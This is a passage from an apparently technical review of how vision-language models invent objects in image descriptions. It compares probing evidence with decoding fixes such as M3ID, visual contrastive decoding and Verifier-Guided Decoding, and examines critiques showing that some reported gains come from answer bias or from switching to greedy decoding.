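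The same model failed differently when it had to match parts of different objects from the same category. It was right 43.8 percent of the time, and the classifier at the answer position did no better. A method that read the image vectors at the marked places scored about 16 points higher than the classifier, so the evidence had reached the language model but not the answer position.

Training 32 attention heads, about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on this task from 43.0 to 71.2 percent on a new set of pictures. Zhang had chosen these heads because they compare the two pictures. The training left the encoder unchanged, so its output must already have contained the evidence. But training randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7 percent, almost as much. This suggests that the language model can learn to use the evidence in several ways, so we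 can infer less about which heads caused the original errors.

Yang and colleagues tested whether their signature for invented objects responds to the image. They covered each of 180 correctly named objects and compared the effect with that of covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture. In one head, attention to the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206 when the object was covered. The captions were fixed in advance, so the test shows that missing evidence changes the attention pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern changes what the model writes.

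They also built a program that uses the signature during generation. When the classifier flags an object, the program goes back to just before the object's name, blocks the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. On the AMBER benchmark, this reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of invented objects from 7.8 to 4.4 percent and hardly changed the share of real objects it mentioned. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of invented objects fell from 7.4 to 1.9 percent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 68.4 to 55.6 percent. These results show that an outside program can use the information, but not that the unmodified model does.

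Changing a model's attention or input gives more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues combined the attention of different heads in the middle layers, which lowered CHAIRi by up to 6.3 points and CHAIRs by up to 24.1. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant parts of a picture, then highlighted them by masking. This improved accuracy without further training for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The models had located useful evidence but had not fully used it.

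### Which errors fit which explanation

Mistakes about obvious properties best fit the explanation that the model fails to use what it sees. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines cases such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. By the models' middle layers, classifiers could identify the visual property almost perfectly (AUROC above 99 percent). But the strength of this internal evidence hardly predicted whether a model would answer correctly (AUROC of 52.8 percent across 3,451 cases from seven models). If weak evidence had caused the errors, its strength should have predicted them much better.

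Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate how often models answer wrongly despite having encoded the relevant evidence. They used classifiers to look in the models' vectors for the object in a question and the property asked about, such as colour, material or shape. They attribute 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's to evidence that the model had encoded but not used. After allowing for classifier mistakes, the lower limits were 77.5 and 61.0 percent. These figures depend on what counts as encoded, since a trained classifier may extract a colour from the vectors in a way the language model has never learned. They also concern properties of objects that are present, so they cannot be applied directly to invented objects, such as a fridge that is not in the image.

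Some spatial errors also look like failures to use what the model sees. *Sophon* (2026) reports that classifiers could read the answers to spatial questions from both the encoder and the language model, although the open models themselves were only 35 to 55 percent accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 described the pictures before answering, it mentioned the correct direction 98 percent of the time but often contradicted itself on questions about rotation.

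Missing evidence is a better explanation when the detail is small or the wrong object closely resembles something in the picture, as with the tall white cupboard. It is also a better explanation when changing only the encoder removes the error, but the left-and-right experiments show that researchers should check the vectors for individual squares before blaming the encoder.

When a model names a fridge because kitchens usually have one, it is harder to tell whether it fails to see or fails to use what it sees, because the only evidence that the fridge is absent is the rest of the room. The detectors show that the model's internal state is often different when it names an absent object, but that difference may reflect a lack of evidence for a fridge more than a clear representation of a kitchen without one. A direct test would be to find cases where a classifier can detect from the image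 vectors alone that there is no fridge, strengthen that information inside the model, and check whether the model stops mentioning a fridge.

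## What happens when decoding gives the image more weight

Contrastive decoding can test the explanation that hallucinations come from language priors. At each step, a program runs the model normally and also with the image missing or degraded, then subtracts part of each word's score in the second run from its score in the first, which gives the image more weight. This should help when the model wrote "fridge" because of its language prior, but not when it misidentified a tall white cupboard as a fridge.

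### How M3ID works

Favero and colleagues built their method, Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID), on the assumption that the image's influence fades as the model writes. Let l_c be a token's log-probability with the image and l_u its log-probability without it. They treat l_c as a mixture of l_u and l*, the log-probability from an imaginary model that never forgets the image:

l_c = g × l* + (1 − g) × l_u, where g = exp(−0.02t)

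Here t is the token's position in the description. Solving for l* gives the score that M3ID uses:

l* = l_c + ((1 − g)/g) × (l_c − l_u)

M3ID selects the token with the highest score. The weight (1 − g)/g starts near 0 and grows to 0.22 at token 10, 0.49 at token 20 and 6.4 at token 100.

The difference l_c − l_u is the logarithm of how much the image changed a word's probability. By Bayes' rule, M3ID therefore ranks words by

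prior × support^(1 + weight),

where "support" is the support from the image. Ordinary greedy decoding is the case with a weight of 0.

In the kitchen example, "fridge" had a probability of 0.26 with the photograph and "toaster" had 0.16. The prior favoured "fridge" by a factor of 10, and the image favoured "toaster" by a factor of 6. At token 10, M3ID raises the 6 to the power 1.22, which gives 8.9. That is still less than 10, so "fridge" wins. "Toaster" wins from token 13 onward, and by token 20 the power is 1.49 and the result is about 14. In "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a", the next word is roughly the eleventh token, so M3ID would still write "fridge" there.

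M3ID applies the correction only when the most probable token has a probability below 0.3. Otherwise it would penalise words that the text correctly predicts, such as "butter" after "Peanut". The threshold also leaves confident errors uncorrected. If "fridge" had a probability of 0.40 with the photograph, M3ID would not apply the correction and would write "fridge" at any position.

Favero and colleagues chose the rate of 0.02 and the threshold of 0.3 by trying several values on 500 separate COCO pictures. The rate is close to 0.016, the rate at which they had measured the image's influence fading.

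### What changed in LLaVA's output

The table shows their main results for two sizes of LLaVA. The POPE figures are averages over its three versions. Another table in the paper has M3ID's POPE accuracies for the two sizes swapped, apparently by mistake.

| Model and method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Cover | POPE accuracy | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 8.1% | 17.5% | 53.3% | 64.9% | 84.0% |
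| With M3ID | 5.9% | 13.8% | 55.1% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| With M3ID and preference training | 5.7% | 13.5% | 55.8% | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 7.4% | 18.5% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 83.7% |
| With M3ID | 5.5% | 13.2% | 54.0% | 77.5% | 61.8% |
| With M3ID and preference training | 5.3% | 12.6% | 54.2% | 79.2% | 59.5% |

M3ID cut the 13B model's hallucination rate, the share of mentioned objects that were invented, by about a quarter. Cover fell by only 1.2 points, so the improvement did not come mainly from saying less. The language-prior explanation predicts this result. The result also shows that the model already had some useful visual evidence, because M3ID can only amplify differences that the image makes. But about three quarters of the errors remained. In those cases, either the evidence was too weak, the threshold switched the correction off, or the image suggested the wrong object.

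The comparison is flawed because the ordinary LLaVA captions were sampled at a temperature of 0.2, while M3ID always took the top token. Sampling at 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, so this probably explains little of the difference, but a greedy baseline would have shown how much.

Two related methods help separate the effect of M3ID's growing weight because they keep the weight constant. Both subtract the model's scores without the image, then take the top token. For the 13B model, each had a CHAIRi of 6.5 percent, about halfway between ordinary LLaVA and M3ID, so a constant extra weight on the image accounts for roughly half of the gain.

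M3ID helped less with detailed descriptions than with shorter captions, although its correction is strongest in long descriptions. When Favero and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, M3ID reduced CHAIRi from 10.1 to 8.8 percent for the 7B model and from 8.5 to 7.8 percent for the 13B model. These are relative reductions of 13 and 8 percent, compared with 27 and 26 percent for the shorter captions. The 7B model's Cover also fell, from 71.1 to 67.4 percent. If fading were the main cause of late errors, M3ID should have helped most with long descriptions, so the results count against that explanation, or at least against M3ID's way of correcting fading.

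They also counted how often M3ID improved a caption and how often it made one worse. It removed all the invented objects from 18 percent of the 13B model's captions and introduced them into 2.4 percent that had none. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table above, because they imply that 7.8 percent of M3ID's captions had an invented object, whereas the main results give 13.2 percent.

The preference-trained version changes the model's own probabilities. Favero and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of captions without human labels. In each pair, the preferred caption came from M3ID. The rejected caption began with the same first sentence, but the model wrote the rest without the image. Training by direct preference optimisation made captions of the preferred kind more probable relative to the rejected kind. The further gains in captioning were within the variation between runs.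 On POPE, accuracy rose by another 4.1 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 13B model, although the training had used only captions.

### When the image gets too much weight

Giving the image still more weight made the captions worse. Favero and colleagues tried several fading rates with the 7B model.

| Fading rate | Weight at token 20 | CHAIRi | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 0 | 8.0% | 53.5% |
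| 0.001 | 0.02 | 7.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.82 | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 7.2% | 45.5% |

At a rate of 0.1, most of the reduction in invented objects disappeared, and the captions mentioned fewer real objects. In one example, ordinary LLaVA described a man walking a dog on a leash, while the over-corrected version described the dog and the leash but left out the man. The leash already makes a person likely, so the photograph adds little to the probability of "man", and M3ID favours words whose probability the photograph raises more. Another over-corrected caption left out a blue van that filled much of the picture.

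The prior also helps with grammar. When the researchers kept the correction always on by setting the threshold to 1, and then strengthened the correction, LLaVA's syntax began to deteriorate. At higher strengths, the model wrote apparently random tokens, some of them in Cyrillic.

These failures limit what we can learn from the method about the causes of hallucination. The language prior makes both "man" and "fridge" more likely, so subtracting it penalises both words. The method measures only how much the image changed a word's probability, which isn't enough to distinguish correct expectations from false ones.

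### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds noise to the picture instead of removing it. The score for each token is

(1 + α) × logit with the original picture − α × logit with the noisy picture.

With the usual setting of α = 1, the score is twice the first logit minus the second. M3ID's score has the same form but replaces the constant α with a weight that grows as the text gets longer.

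Suppose that, with the noisy kitchen photograph as input, the model gives "fridge" a probability of 0.28 and "toaster" 0.06 (illustrative numbers). With α = 1, a token's new probability is proportional to the square of its original probability divided by its probability with noise. This ratio is 0.26²/0.28 ≈ 0.24 for "fridge" and 0.16²/0.06 ≈ 0.43 for "toaster", so "toaster" is now nearly twice as likely as "fridge". VCD normally samples from the new probabilities, so it can still write "fridge".

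Subtraction can also promote nonsense, because a very improbable token gets a high score if noise makes it more improbable still. VCD therefore uses a cut-off, called the adaptive plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose original probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. In the kitchen example, it removes every token with an original probability below 0.026.

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with ordinary sampling on POPE. On the adversarial COCO questions, accuracy rose from 79.0 to 80.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.8 to 79.6 percent for InstructBLIP. The models' figures imply that InstructBLIP accepted fewer absent objects with VCD, 20 percent instead of 27, while LLaVA-1.5 accepted more, 22 percent instead of 15. LLaVA-1.5 therefore hallucinated more, if a wrong "yes" counts as a hallucination, but its accuracy still rose because it confirmed many more of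 the objects that were present.

### Matching the gains with sham methods

Yin and colleagues argue that gains like these are unrelated to reducing hallucination. They first test greedy decoding, which has no randomness for VCD to remove. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2 percent of COCO's random questions, although "yes" is correct for half of them. VCD raised that share to 46.4 percent and accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent.

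The shift happens because noise hides objects. The model mostly answers "no" when asked about them in the noisy run, so subtracting that run pushes the final answer towards "yes". This helps a model that says "yes" too rarely but harms one that says it too often. On the adversarial questions from GQA, another set of photographs, greedy decoding already gave 54.0 percent "yes" answers. VCD raised this to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

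They then built two sham methods that favour "yes" without making better use of the image. One adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO with greedy decoding. The figures for how often the model said "yes" to absent objects are calculated from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers.

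| Method | Accuracy, random | Absent accepted, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Absent accepted, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 2% | 83.6% | 9% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 8% | 81.9% | 21% |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 3% | 83.7% | 10% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 5% | 83.6% | 17% |

Changing close calls to "yes" beat VCD on both sets of questions. All three methods accepted more absent objects than greedy decoding did, and VCD accepted the most.

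The rest of the argument is that VCD's cut-off can raise scores by restricting sampling. In the earlier example of the absent cell phone, the 8.8 percent for "Yes" is less than a tenth of the 91.2 percent for "No", so the cut-off removes "Yes" and the model can only answer "No". Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off alone, without the second run. On COCO's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 80.2 percent with ordinary sampling, 81.1 with VCD and 81.8 with just the cut-off. On the random questions, the cut-off accounted for 1.8 of VCD's 4.2-point gain, and the shift towards "yes" could explain some or all of the other 2.4.

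A related method, instruction contrastive decoding, uses a misleading instruction instead of a noisy picture for its second run. With the same model, its scores were identical to those of the cut-off alone on all three versions of the COCO questions.

Since a sham method matches VCD's gains on POPE, those gains are not evidence that VCD makes better use of the image, although VCD may still work differently from the sham. The caption results are stronger evidence against VCD, because a shift towards "yes" cannot affect them. With greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 7.2 to 8.1 percent and the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6 to 25.4 percent. With sampling, CHAIRi was 7.7 percent without correction, 8.3 with VCD and 7.4 with the cut-off alone.

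In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the subtraction targets hallucinations at all. For POPE questions that the model had answered "yes", they measured how far each method pushed the answer towards "no". A useful method would push harder when the object was absent. VCD pushed a wrong "yes" harder than a correct one 52.3 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet a simple classifier could detect whether the object was present from the model's internal vectors as early as the eighth layer.

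Two other methods did better on this measure. Instruction contrastive decoding reached 63.9 percent, and self-introspective decoding, whose second run keeps only the image vectors that had received the least attention, reached 69.1 percent. Bendre and colleagues consider even these relationships too weak to be useful. On average, self-introspective decoding also pushed wrong answers towards "yes", though less strongly than correct ones.

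They also replaced the subtraction with random noise of about the same size and kept the cut-off. The resulting captions had CHAIR scores as good as before or better. Greedy decoding accounted for most of the caption improvement that earlier papers had credited to the three methods.

No published defence of VCD seems to address these tests directly. Some later papers do report the controls the critics ask for. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses greedy decoding as its baseline and reports accuracy gains on POPE of up to 10.2 percent. It also reports how far the share of "yes" answers is from balanced, a gap its method reduced by an average of 15.59 percent. This is a fairer comparison, but a sham method that moved the answers towards balance might still produce much of the gain.

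### How much of this applies to M3ID

Yin and colleagues did not test M3ID, and their criticisms apply to some of its results more than others.

The POPE results are the most open to doubt. M3ID moved LLaVA's answers away from "yes", whereas VCD moved them towards it. The direction depends on which answer the second run favours. LLaVA probably leaned towards "yes" without an image, so subtracting M3ID's image-free run favoured "no". The original 13B model answered "yes" 83.7 percent of the time, so any push towards "no" was likely to improve its score.

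The published figures imply that the 13B model with M3ID accepted 34 percent of absent objects instead of 70 percent, but confirmed only 89 percent of present objects instead of 97.5 percent. Its accuracy rose from 63.8 to 77.5 percent. By a rough estimate, a stricter standard for answering "yes" could have raised accuracy to about 76 percent without any better use of the picture. This estimate assumes that the model's preference for "yes" varies between questions along two bell curves of equal width, one for present objects and one for absent ones. Because the result depends heavily on the shape of the curves, only a control method that favours "no" without making better use of the picture could show whether M3ID does more than make the model say "no" more often.

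The threshold of 0.3 also makes little sense for POPE. When nearly all the probability is on "yes" and "no", one of them always exceeds 0.3, so the correction would never switch on. The researchers must have used a higher threshold for these questions, or none.

None of Yin and colleagues' explanations can account for the fall in CHAIRi from 7.4 to 5.5 percent in M3ID's captioning results. Captioning has no yes-or-no answers, so a bias toward "yes" can't improve the score. M3ID also has no cut-off that turns sampling into greedy decoding, and its baseline was already close to greedy. The most useful check would be the one with random noise, which nobody seems to have run on M3ID.

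Later tests of M3ID were less favourable. Ha and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP for detailed descriptions of COCO pictures, using ordinary sampling. M3ID reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 17.3 to 15.9 percent but raised InstructBLIP's from 18.5 to 21.4 percent. In the original tests, with shorter captions, it had lowered InstructBLIP's scores. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the two studies used different prompts and decoding rules, and M3ID removes the image differently in the two models.

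*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quantity that M3ID amplifies, the difference between each token's log-probability with the image and with the image vectors set to zero. In captions for 50 COCO pictures, this difference separated invented objects from other tokens with an AUROC of 58.8 percent, where guessing would score 50. Invented objects made up 1.60 percent of the tokens with the lowest differences and 0.43 percent of those in the second-highest tenth.

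That is a weak signal, though the comparison seems to include articles and other words that depend little on the image and are never hallucinated. Comparing only object names would be a better test of M3ID.

Zhao and colleagues also built a decoding method, SAFE, that penalises tokens with low differences. On LLaVA-1.5, SAFE did better than beam search on POPE's random questions (89.0 percent against 86.7) but worse on the adversarial ones (82.6 against 83.6). Zhao and colleagues counted 16.0 invented objects per 100 tokens in SAFE's captions, against 16.2 for beam search. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, SAFE's score was more than double that of any other method. They are cautious about that result because a single GPT-based judge produced the scores and may have favoured SAFE's conservative answers.

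### Reusing the first token

Ha and colleagues' own method, First Logit Boosting, avoids the second run. It saves the logits from the first position in the description and adds a fraction of them, growing from 0 towards 0.3, to the logits at every later position. The idea is that the image's influence is strongest at the start, when objects in the picture tend to have higher logits than absent ones.

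On the AMBER benchmark, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's share of invented objects from 11.5 to 6.1 percent, with almost no change in the share of real objects mentioned. For InstructBLIP, the share of invented objects fell from 11.6 to 9.0 percent. The model ran at nearly its normal speed, while VCD and M3ID took about twice as long.

The stored logits do more than preserve visual evidence, however. The most probable first token is "The", so adding these logits makes later sentences more likely to begin with "The" too. Ha and colleagues separated the two effects:

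| Logits added | Invented objects |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| Nouns only | 9.2% |
| "The" only | 6.5% |
| All | 5.7% |

Most of the gain came from the word "the", which has no visual content but probably helps by leading the model back to objects it has already named. In the paper's data, about 6 percent of the objects named after "the" were invented, compared with 23 percent after "a".

Even the effect of the nouns is uncertain. First Logit Boosting uses the same cut-off as VCD, but the baseline was ordinary sampling. The cut-off alone could therefore account for the improvement from 11.9 to 9.2 percent, and Ha and colleagues did not test it separately.

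### Correcting only the doubtful objects

Verifier-Guided Decoding, the 2026 method that goes back and blocks a doubtful object's name, leaves the rest of the description alone. Yang and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, so a change from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain its results. The next table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B using the AMBER benchmark. Ha and colleagues ran the tests for the rows with a sampling baseline, and Yang and colleagues ran the others.

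| Method | Baseline | Invented objects | Real objects mentioned | Time compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Sampling | 11.5% → 9.9% | 50.1% → 51.2% | About 2 times |
| M3ID | Sampling | 11.5% → 9.8% | 50.1% → 55.6% | About 2 times |
| First Logit Boosting | Sampling | 11.5% → 6.1% | 50.1% → 50.4% | About the same |
| VCD | Greedy | 7.8% → 8.7% | 51.0% → 50.8% | About 2 times |
| Verifier-Guided Decoding | Greedy | 7.8% → 4.4% | 51.0% → 50.8% | 1.6 times |

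Whether VCD appears to help depends on the baseline. Plain greedy decoding, at 7.8 percent, also produced fewer invented objects than M3ID did in the sampling tests. First Logit Boosting still did better than greedy decoding, but by a much smaller margin than it did against sampling. These comparisons across studies are only approximate, because the two groups' set-ups may differ in other ways.

Verifier-Guided Decoding has a threshold that controls how readily it intervenes. The result in the table uses a setting meant to leave 90 percent of real objects alone. At a setting meant to leave 70 percent alone, invented objects fell to 2.8 percent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, to 38.2 percent. The loss of real objects varies between models. Qwen2-VL lost many even at the gentler setting. Shikra lost fewer, as its share of real objects mentioned fell from 51.1 to 47.4 percent,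 while its share of invented objects fell from 11.4 to 4.3 percent.

How well this method works depends on the classifier that finds the doubtful objects. When Yang and colleagues used only the model's confidence to trigger corrections, the share of invented objects rose from 7.8 to 8.5 percent. This is also a problem for M3ID, which uses a confidence threshold to decide when the model needs no correction.

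The classifier was trained on objects that CHAIR had labelled as real or invented, so its good results on CHAIR and similar tests partly reflect that training. Yang and colleagues therefore applied it, without retraining, to 4,500 pictures from the nocaps collection and checked the captions against a different set of labels. The classifier left 85 percent of the captions unchanged. The share of captions naming an object that people had verified as absent fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent. That is a relative reduction of 11 percent, compared with 44 percent on AMBER. VCD raised the share to 10.2 percent.

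Verifier-Guided Decoding leaves the balance between the prior and the image unchanged, unlike M3ID. It blocks the word "fridge" whether the error came from what kitchens usually contain or from a white cupboard that looks like a fridge. This makes it better suited to removing invented objects than to finding out why the model names them.
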